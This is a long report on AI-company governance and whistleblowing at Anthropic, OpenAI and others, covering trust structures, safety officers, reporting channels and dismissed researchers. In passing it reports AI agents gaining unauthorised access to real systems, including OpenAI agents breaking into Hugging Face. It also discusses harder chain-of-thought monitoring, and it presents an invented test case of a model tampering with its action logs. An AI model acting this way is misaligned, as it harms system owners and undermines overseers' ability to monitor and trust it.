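An override could weaken the Trust even if nobody ever used it. Trustees who know that investors can abolish their powers may avoid decisions that would provoke investors to do so. They might elect sensible directors for years, then hesitate to support a delay that would cost billions of dollars. Outsiders could not tell whether the trustees had held back or had never needed to act.

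Anthropic had itself disclosed the override in a 2023 announcement. It expected most changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But "failsafe" provisions also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not specify the size of that supermajority, but said it would rise as the Trust gained power.

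The designers had two conflicting aims. They wanted the Trust to be hard to get around when the stakes were high, but they also wanted a way to repair it, because they thought people seldom get something like this right on the first try. As a compromise, they made the threshold for overriding the Trust rise over time, on the theory that the company would gradually learn whether the structure worked while its decisions became more dangerous. According to the lawyers' account for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the override also protects stockholders' interests.

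These reasons are better than critics sometimes allow. Without an override, five people who choose their own successors would control most of the board of one of the world's most valuable companies, and hardly anyone could correct them if they became careless or wrong. Making trustees impossible to remove wouldn't help employees if those trustees ignored their concerns. The stronger complaint is that for three years Anthropic didn't say who could use the override. That determines whether it is a sensible way to correct the trustees or a way for investors to get what they want.

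In early October 2026, it was still not publicly known how stockholders could overrule the Trust. The charter examined by loops had no provision for this, and it required the Trust's consent to convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares. He concluded that the override must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The charter also implied that the Trust was party to a separate, unpublished voting agreement, which might commit it to appointing directors in certain ways.

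### Who could overrule the trustees after the listing

The registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October describes five classes of stock. Lichtenberg adds some detail about who holds them.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
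| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

Outside investors can't outvote the founders under this arrangement, no matter how many shares they buy. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. That reading fits with the creation of Class E, which gives employees no money but, according to Popular AI, lets them vote on specified protections.

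The founders would first have to agree among themselves, because a majority of them decides how their Class F share is voted. While all seven remain, that takes four. If no majority forms, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, which would give outside investors a great deal of influence.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders therefore own about a tenth of the company, and their Class A shares add at least 5 percentage points to their 50.1 percent of the general vote. That gives them about 55 percent or more, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. On Mowshowitz's reading, they still need the employees' support to overrule the Trust.

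In 2024, critics feared that Amazon, Google and other investors would remove trustees who got in the way of profit. The concern now is mostly about the founders and staff, the groups that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave because they had no vote, but Anthropic's apparently have one and could help the founders overrule the trustees without anybody resigning.

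This is bad news for a researcher whose concern is unpopular inside the company. If the founders want to release a model and most colleagues think the warning is overblown, the coalition that could strip the trustees of their power already exists. A researcher whom colleagues believe is in a better position, because founders who wanted to punish the Trust for backing a well-founded warning would have to win over the people who work with the model every day, some of whom presumably joined because of the company's mission. How the employees would vote probably depends a lot on whether they could see the evidence.

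Money would influence them too. After a listing, employees who own stock would see from the share price, within minutes, how much investors think a delayed release costs. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. At the offer price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, and the pledge would leave each founder about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their personal motive to put profit first, although they may also want the shares they give away to be worth as much as possible.

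### What else changes with the listing

Before the listing, investors holding preferred stock elected one director. The founders now normally use their Class F share to elect all three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. An employee with a concern about a decision the founders support can't expect much help from those three, and needs all four of the Trust's directors to outvote them.

The Trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which excuses it from having an independent committee for nominations and corporate governance. According to KSL, Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The Trust was meant to make the board more independent of the founders, but it allows one of them to help run the committee that handles board membership.

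The balance could later change again. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the Trust's stock does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once the share is gone. The board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. If the trustees keep their power to remove directors at will, the longer terms shouldn't slow them down much.

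The filing also covers the possible loss of the Class T stock. If someone not bound by the mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. An employee could still appeal to the directors' legal duty, but would have no independent trustees to enforce it.

That duty is vague. Academics interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company had wide freedom to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The trustees also have no agreed measure to show that a director who voted for a risky release struck the wrong balance.

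### What the trustees learn

The trustees' main regular source of information on risks is the Risk Reports that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires, and these may come too late to alert them to a dispute. For example, a researcher might object to a release in September, when the latest report describes the company's models as of July. The two examples of notice that loops gives are about who obtains a model or gains control of the company. From such notice, the trustees would learn that Anthropic was transferring a powerful model to another firm, but not that its own safety staff were arguing about a launch.

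The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders, and may exchange a good deal of information with them. But these are mostly the people the trustees are meant to check. Anthropic did not say in either of its two announcements how often the trustees meet. At least three of the four have demanding jobs elsewhere, so their time is probably as limited as that of OpenAI's committee members.

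### Outside reviews of Risk Reports

Since April 2026, the trustees have been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This may be their most useful power for judging a technical concern, because it gives them access to expertise they lack, and their approval makes it harder for management to pick a lenient reviewer.

A review by the evaluation group METR gives an idea of the information trustees could receive. On 20 October 2026, METR published its assessment of the section of a Risk Report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, so a trustee who read only the review's conclusion might have been reassured.

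METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If METR is right, the next, more capable model could pose a higher risk even if Anthropic were just as careful as before. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

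METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The trustees receive the Risk Reports too, but they may not know which details are concerning. With METR's findings, they could ask the company and the directors they elect what Anthropic was doing about its monitoring before the next model arrived.

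A review like this suits a concern about the company's methods, such as a researcher's claim that a test measures the wrong thing. The reviewers can say whether the claim is plausible, and the researcher's manager can't simply set the claim aside. The process is poorly suited to urgent concerns. METR published its review about three months after the date of the claim it assessed, and a model due out a week after that date would have had millions of users by then. The reviewers also only advise, so the directors would still have to decide whether to delay anything.

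Anthropic uses outside reviewers in other cases too. After disclosing on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, it said it planned an independent review with METR. An employee who knew about such an incident would want to know whether the trustees had been told, and couldn't assume they had, because the RSP's internal reporting channel leads to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

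### Writing to a trustee directly

Anthropic's announcements describe how the trustees deal with the board, the company's leaders and stockholders. The announcements mention no channel for staff to contact the trustees, no promise that a trustee will reply and no protection for employees who write. The unpublished trust agreement may cover some of this, but a rule that employees can't read won't encourage many of them to raise concerns.

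The trustees are public figures, so an employee could find a trustee's work address and write anyway. But emailing a trustee at Harvard or a think tank would send confidential material outside the company's systems and may break a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic could also argue that SB 53 doesn't protect the email, because a trustee is not a colleague and doesn't manage staff.

An employee can avoid most of the danger by sending no evidence. The trustees can request information, so a short note is enough if it identifies the test report they should ask for, much as Helen Toner asked for OpenAI's review paperwork. Filing the same concern through the company's internal channel would also be sensible, since the law protects that report more clearly.

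The note could still identify its author if only four people knew about the test. A trustee can reduce this risk by requesting several reports at once or asking for an outside review of the whole subject. It is unclear whether the current trustees would think to do this. Anthropic could easily remove much of the uncertainty by publishing an address for messages that only the trustees can read and stating that nobody will punish an employee for using it.

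### Replacing directors takes longer than stopping a release

Suppose an employee's note about a risk convinces a trustee that Anthropic should delay a model due out in three days. The trustees can't order a delay, but they can ask the four directors whom the Trust elects to vote for one. If the other three directors want the release, all four have to vote for the delay.

If one of the four refuses, the trustees can remove that director, but until they find a replacement the vote would be three against three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could then break the tie. The trustees would need a willing successor ready by Thursday. They had more than four months to fill the seat Kreps left and had not filled it by early October.

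A phone call from a worried trustee might be enough, because directors know who elected them and most would take the concern seriously. But the threat of removal has less force with people like Hastings, a billionaire, or Narasimhan, who already runs a large company, because neither needs the seat. Not needing it may also make them more willing to stand up to the founders.

OpenAI's committee has an easier task that week, because three of its five members together could presumably halt the release. OpenAI's arrangement is clearly better for a concern about one model and one date, provided the committee hears of the concern.

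The Trust is better suited to a slower problem, such as an executive who keeps misleading the board about safety work. The trustees would have time to request documents, commission a review and find new directors, who could then dismiss the executive. The trustees may also be harder to remove than the members of OpenAI's committee, whom the Foundation's board could presumably replace. Anthropic's founders would apparently have to persuade their own employees before overruling the Trust.

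## Safety officers, hotlines and executive councils as first readers

Company staff have usually read a concern and decided whether it matters before it reaches a trustee or director. At Anthropic that reader may be the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and at OpenAI it is often the Compliance team. These staff can act within hours, which a part-time board rarely can. But they work for, or alongside, the executives whose decisions an employee may be complaining about.

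### The officer who approves releases and hears complaints

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the RSO has at least six duties:

- propose changes to the policy;
- approve decisions to develop or release models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- check that major contracts fit the policy;
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
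- receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy;
- decide how to interpret and apply the policy.

An employee who thinks a release broke the policy may be complaining to the RSO who approved it. The RSO also settles any disagreement between them about what the policy requires.

The RSO and the chief executive also approve each Risk Report together. They decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what it means for the company's plans. The board and the Trust normally receive the report only afterwards.

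The trustees have something close to a veto in only one case. If a decision to go ahead rests in major part on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. But someone first has to decide that the argument played a major part, and questions of interpretation go to the RSO.

One argument for giving one person all these jobs is speed. An RSO who learns that a test result is wrong can withhold approval the same day, whereas a separate complaints officer would have to persuade the RSO first. The arrangement should work well when somebody else has made an honest mistake, but it works badly when the RSO made the mistake or had a motive to overlook it.

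In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer, held the post until October 2024. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, and was still in the role in December 2025.

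Both men are co-founders, and both had another senior job at a company that exists to build more capable models. Kaplan, who may still be the RSO, would lose about $200 million on paper if the share price fell 1 percent from November's offer price, or $40 million excluding the shares he has pledged to give away. There is no public sign that either man mishandled a report, but few companies would let someone with that much at stake in a product also hear complaints about its safety.

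### What Anthropic promises people who report

Anthropic published its rules for reporting breaches of the RSP in December 2025. AIWI called it the first big AI company to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is a little generous, because SB 53, which requires an anonymous channel, took effect two weeks later.

Staff could report anonymously through software from NAVEX, the company whose records Stubben and Welch studied. Reports went to the RSO, except those about the RSO, which went to the president, Daniela Amodei. AIWI thought the policy also covered research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. If so, it covers some of the outsiders whom SB 53 leaves out.

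Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and published the new version on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. A researcher with three odd transcripts may find this much easier than making a formal accusation.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, apparently the latest, took effect on 8 July. It requires the company to give staff a choice of recipients for reports, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director.

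These rules guarantee less independence than they seem to. Daniela Amodei is both an executive and a director, so she could satisfy both requirements alone. The December arrangement, in which she received reports about the RSO, would still comply. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO. Anthropic could meet the rules much more convincingly by naming a director the Trust elected.

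It is also unclear how much an employee gains by avoiding the RSO. The RSO's duties include dealing with reports as well as receiving them, so the other executive might pass a report on to them. An employee who wants to keep the RSO out could first ask who would see the report.

Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not the company has substantiated them. Anthropic also promises to tell the board promptly if it substantiates a report and finds that it involves a material safety risk. This is useful, but the prompt notice comes only after the company's own investigation. If that investigation wrongly clears everyone, the directors will hear about the report in the next quarterly update, up to three months later.

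A researcher can also get a criticism to the directors without filing a complaint. Before Anthropic approves a Risk Report, it asks staff for feedback on weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the RSO must then share that feedback, along with the report, with the board and the Trust. This may be the best route for a concern about how Anthropic measures risk, because the employee doesn't have to accuse anyone or prove a breach. But it is slow, and the directors normally see the feedback after the decision.

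Staff need to see the evidence to criticise it. Until July, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff with regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The company gave two plausible reasons, its growth and the sensitivity of some information. But fewer employees can now notice when a figure in the full report doesn't match a test they ran.

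Some safety concerns may not fit the RSP channel. Anthropic says its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it has to meet SB 53, covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, whereas the RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. A researcher might think the company understated a model's hacking ability. That could breach California law without breaching the RSP, and the anonymous channel Anthropic describes is specifically for the RSP. AIWI noted that, as of December, Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct.

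Anthropic also commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Because the company must document every employee report and the resulting findings, reviewers could check whether any report had been ignored. The review covers only procedure, so they wouldn't assess whether the Responsible Scaling Officer was right to reject a report.

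### OpenAI's two kinds of concern

OpenAI (2026) says it opened a 24-hour hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. In its first published policy, OpenAI (2024) asked staff to speak up about misconduct. The version that OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January 2026 is much longer and has a separate process for AI safety concerns.

At OpenAI, misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentionally breaking a policy on AI safety. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has breached a rule. OpenAI's examples include gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and new risks from a model's capabilities. A researcher who thinks the company followed its policy but tested for the wrong thing can therefore report this at OpenAI as an AI safety concern. At Anthropic,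 the same report is hard to file as a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns in the ordinary course of work, because judging them takes a lot of context. If that fails, staff can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata of anonymous reports, though their contents can still identify the author.

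Compliance then consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it can stop there. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "as appropriate". Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the SAG, a group of the company's own leaders, reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards, and senior management makes the final decision.

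A compliance officer probably can't judge whether a sabotage test is any good, but can sensibly ask who made a decision and what they knew. Those questions would catch a launch team that kept a bad result from its bosses, but not executives who saw the result, understood it and released the model anyway, because the right people would have decided with enough information. An employee with that concern needs it to reach the SSC, and has to rely on Compliance to recognize why it should go there.

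OpenAI's process for safety concerns is also looser than its process for misconduct. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. In the part of the policy on safety concerns, OpenAI promises only that Compliance will follow up and say when its review has ended, and adds that this review is not a formal investigation.

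In other ways the policy is broad. It applies to contractors and others who provide services to OpenAI, though it asks contractors to take a concern to their own employer first if it is not an emergency and doesn't involve OpenAI's staff. It tells everyone that they may report to an outside authority without informing the company, and gives the California attorney general's hotline as an example.

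An OpenAI employee in the European Union could also have clearer protection than a colleague in California. In the EU, the company needs the explicit consent of anyone who reports a concern before it discloses their identity beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure. The policy has no such rule for San Francisco. According to its European appendix, the law may also protect someone who goes to the press about an imminent danger to the public.

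OpenAI prohibits retaliation in every country, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. Any employer would want that exclusion, since otherwise an employee who performs poorly could avoid criticism by filing a report. But the exclusion also means that a dispute about retaliation may depend on whether a manager's sudden criticism was honest.

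### An invented case: the missing test runs

Suppose a company gives a new model 200 simulated office tasks to see whether it tampers with the logs that record its actions. A researcher who helped run the test counts 18 cases of tampering, a rate of 9 percent. The launch document reports three cases in 185 tasks, or less than 2 percent, because someone has thrown out 15 of the runs with tampering as faulty. Ten days before the release, the researcher has looked at those runs, thinks most of them were sound, and believes somebody removed them to get the model approved.

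At Anthropic, the researcher first has to show that the false figure falls under the RSP. The policy commits the company to candid Risk Reports, but not every new model comes with one, and the figure might appear only in a launch document. The researcher can argue that the RSO must base release approvals on risk assessments, and that relying on false figures defeats the purpose of that requirement. The argument seems good, but the RSO would be entitled to interpret the policy differently.

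The researcher then chooses between the RSO and another executive. If the RSO knew nothing about the missing runs, telling the RSO is probably the quickest way to stop the release at either company. An RSO who had agreed to remove the runs might reply that discarding faulty runs is normal practice. Anthropic would still have to investigate and document its findings, but the RSP doesn't specify who may declare a complaint unfounded.

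If the researcher accuses the RSO of misconduct, a director must be among the recipients from the start. A more cautious report, which gives the two sets of numbers and blames nobody, could take almost three months to reach the board. This gives the researcher an incentive to make an accusation they may not be able to support. The researcher could instead honestly write that the RSO's approval is based on figures they believe are wrong, and ask that a director see the report for that reason.

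At OpenAI, the same facts could count as misconduct or as a safety concern. Deliberately misstating the results is probably an intentional breach of policy, so the researcher's report would lead to an investigation. The investigators report their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome, which could be awkward if managers wanted the release. If the researcher reports a safety concern instead, Compliance asks whether the decision was made with enough information. The case fits that question unusually well, because nobody could have had enough information if 15 bad runs were missing. But Compliance would have to ask an expert whether the runs were faulty, and the expert might belong to the team that removed them.

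| | Anthropic's RSP channel | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it first | The RSO or another executive; a director too if it concerns the RSO | Compliance, if it comes through the Integrity Line | Compliance, then experts on the subject |
| Who can close it | Not specified | The investigators, after agreeing the outcome with a manager | Compliance, working with the experts |
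| Deadline | "Promptly" | Acknowledgement in two business days; update within 30 days | None |
| When a director learns of it | At once if it concerns the RSO; promptly if the company confirms a material safety risk; otherwise in a quarterly update | If the company tells the Audit Committee | If Compliance takes it to the SSC |

SB 53 also requires a quarterly report to directors at both companies, if the law covers the researcher and the concern. In all three columns, no director has to hear about the missing runs before the release unless the researcher's complaint is about the RSO.

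At OpenAI, the researcher could file the concern under both headings, alleging in one sentence that somebody deliberately misstated the results and warning in another that the people approving the release don't have the real figures. That should trigger the misconduct deadlines, and Compliance might still take the matter to the SSC before launch. Listing the 15 runs by number would also help, because a reader could then compare them with the launch document in an hour or two. Kolter or Christiano could probably do that unaided if the list reached them.

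The researcher may want a lawyer before doing any of this. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends independent legal advice before an employee reports anything serious. It notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial markets, protects people from retaliation only if they have also reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Act would therefore not protect a researcher who told only the RSO. This could matter at Anthropic now that its shares are on the market, because an employee might think that a false safety figure had also misled investors.

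### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Outsiders can't tell how most other AI companies would handle a report about the missing test runs. In January 2026, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. In December 2025, it had also listed the French company Mistral, and noted that some companies had published parts of their policies. These companies may well have working channels, since SB 53 now requires the largest developers to run one, but people deciding whether to take a job there can't read the rules first.

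Google DeepMind has at least described its councils. A researcher there might take the missing runs to the Responsibility and Safety Council or to whoever runs the launch review, without knowing who would settle a dispute with the launch team. The AGI Futures Council includes directors, but it deals with long-term questions, so it would be an unsuitable place to send a complaint about next week's release.

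Meta and xAI have not published a whistleblowing policy or, as far as is known, answers to any of the questions in the table. Microsoft was not among the six companies in AIWI's December comparison. The company shared the Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI in 2023, but in the India episode the joint panel did not ensure that OpenAI's directors heard about a missed review.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's audit committee to set up a way for employees to complain anonymously about accounting. A Microsoft or Meta employee who thinks the company has overstated its revenue can therefore use a channel that directors are responsible for, but the act doesn't guarantee one to an employee who thinks the company has overstated a model's safety. Anthropic has had to meet the accounting rule since its listing, and could choose to let the same directors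 receive safety concerns.

Drew says in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's revision could push other companies to publish their policies. Publishing has a downside for them, because critics could then find fault with the details. GovAI counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted a safety framework like the RSP. Employees can report breaches of such a framework, so it would be natural for a company to publish the name of the person who reads those reports alongside it.

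### How AIWI grades the policies

AIWI has done the most detailed outside assessment of these channels. It began by comparing OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy with the European Union's whistleblowing directive and with best-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. It also checked the policy's promises against what the companies reported doing, using data from the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. Lawyers, academics and a former Apple whistleblower contributed to or reviewed the work.

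The assessment found seven main problems with the 2024 policy. OpenAI's lawyers, whose duty is to protect the company, had too much control over reports. The reporting system had no independent oversight and no published measure of whether it worked. Staff had no assurance that anyone would reply to them, and couldn't easily tell which reports would lead to an investigation. The policy also left unclear who could learn a reporter's identity and whether the promise not to retaliate was legally binding.

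AIWI made 13 recommendations and judged that OpenAI's January 2026 policy at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It praised the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the new deadlines, although OpenAI attached those deadlines to misconduct reports. AIWI called the score preliminary, and "at least partly" could include both thorough fixes and minor changes in wording.

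Several of the remaining gaps would affect the researcher with the missing runs. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct route to the SSC. It is unclear how independent Compliance is from OpenAI's executives, and there is no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI also found no commitment to the monthly updates to the reporter or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. The law applies even if OpenAI's policy omits these requirements, but an employee who has read only the policy wouldn't know to ask for monthly updates.

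Anthropic does better at keeping its board informed, because its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promises the board quarterly updates. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy covers a wider range of concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative called it the most comprehensive from any leading AI company, which is fair, but the only other policy was Anthropic's, which was limited to breaches of the RSP.

AIWI was also encouraged that OpenAI lets all its staff use the anonymous channel. It took this as a sign that the company regards every employee as a "covered employee" under SB 53. That reading of the law would be welcome, but open access to the channel is weak evidence that OpenAI holds it, because a company can let everyone use its hotline and still argue in court that a particular engineer was not covered.

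A separate scale measures only how much companies disclose. A company reaches the first level by publishing its policy, and the second by also publishing how staff use the system and what comes of their reports. By December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the first level, and no AI company had reached the second. AIWI thought Anthropic might be the first to do so, because it had promised to monitor its system and have outsiders review it. Anthropic had also informally given METR some information on how its channel was used.

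### Whether staff know about the channels and trust them

A well-written policy does little good if employees have never heard of it. AIWI says it has evidence that many people at AI companies don't know, understand or trust their employer's whistleblowing policy. The group campaigns for better policies and helps people in trouble with their employers, so it may hear disproportionately from those who have had a bad experience. The companies could find out more reliably by asking all their staff.

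Some of the measures that AIWI proposes would be easy to collect. A company could record how many reports it received, what share were anonymous and how many reporters later suffered retaliation, and it could ask reporters how satisfied they were. A high share of anonymous reports may mean that staff are afraid to sign them. At a company that receives only five serious safety reports a year, publishing much detail could identify someone, but the total and the longest time a report took to reach a director would be fairly safe to release.

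Until such figures exist, employees have to judge a channel by what they know of the people who run it. AIWI suggests asking how the company treated earlier reporters, whether senior managers are likely to know about the problem already, and whether fixing it would cost the company money. Its Third Opinion service also lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. A researcher who isn't sure whether it is normal to discard 15 test runs could ask there first to find out whether the matter is worth taking to the RSO or Compliance.

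## What has happened to employees who raised concerns

Public evidence of how AI companies treat staff who raise concerns comes mostly from a few cases, and most of the best-known ones are from OpenAI. Several people there lost their jobs after raising concerns. Each time, the company gave a different reason for the dismissal, and outsiders haven't seen enough evidence to know who is right.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

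Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, and sent it to some board members only after a serious security incident. By his account, management was unhappy that he had gone to the board, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

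OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, was dismissed at the same time. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that, in his case, it was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he also claimed OpenAI told him it was dismissing him rather than warning him again "because of the security memo".

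If that is true, OpenAI punished him for informing its directors, whatever he did with the other document. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

Office politics may also have played a part in Aschenbrenner's dismissal. The Decoder describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Sam Altman five months earlier. Mowshowitz writes that before firing Aschenbrenner, OpenAI asked him about his team's loyalty to the company and his own activity during the board crisis.

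The earlier warning is probably more worrying for a researcher than the dismissal. Aschenbrenner says he received it only for sending a memo to the board, before anyone accused him of a leak. It isn't known whether the directors who read the memo heard about the warning.

### Shane Jones's letter to Microsoft's board

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found in December 2023 that he could get around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its products. He reported this to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. He then published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did.

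On 6 March 2024, after writing to members of Congress, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission. He said that Microsoft's Copilot Designer produced violent and sexualised images even from harmless requests, and that the company had refused to withdraw the tool or add warnings. He asked the directors for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents.

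Microsoft replied that it had strong internal channels for such concerns and encouraged employees to use them. Jones said he had been doing so for three months. OpenAI said the technique he had reported did not get past its safety systems. Within days of his letter becoming public, CNBC found that Copilot Designer was blocking some of the requests he had complained about.

There is no public sign that Microsoft dismissed Jones over this, so his case is less discouraging than Aschenbrenner's. But Microsoft partly fixed the problem only after the press took an interest, and it is unclear whether the board did anything. Jones's claim was also easier for journalists to check than a researcher's concern about an unreleased model would be, because anyone could test it by typing a request into a public product.

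### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their equity, including what had already vested. OpenAI was then worth about $80 billion (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*), so for many people their equity was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, estimated that his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

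Vox revealed the agreements on 17 May. Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

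The agreements discouraged former employees from raising concerns when they might otherwise have spoken most freely, because their employer could no longer dismiss them. They also covered many people with relevant knowledge. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* reproduced a list of the safety researchers known to have left OpenAI in the previous six months. A private letter to a director might not have counted as criticism under the agreement, but few people would have risked their savings on that interpretation.

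The agreements were secret, so a board that waited for complaints about them would have heard very few. OpenAI withdrew the agreements within a week of the first news story, and there is no public sign that its directors had objected before then.

### Two earlier disputes in 2026

Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI, opposed the company's decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that OpenAI dismissed her early in 2026, after a leave of absence. The company says she discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily judge the accusation, because companies seldom publish the evidence in personnel cases and often have good reasons not to.

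Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that attributes this account to The New York Times. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August.

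Nobody has said publicly that the two employees suffered for speaking up. They seem to have raised an accurate concern with people who could have acted on it but chose not to. It is not known whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard about the concern.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni worked on whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak had helped find out why this monitoring had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models, and he was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to make their models harder to monitor. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments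 that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used it.

The Wall Street Journal later reported how the investigation began, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). In early September, The Information published an article about a design that improved Astra's performance but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in together with METR. OpenAI found that the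 three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him.

OpenAI had some reason to be nervous about its secrets. Weeks earlier, one of its engineers had been arrested on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

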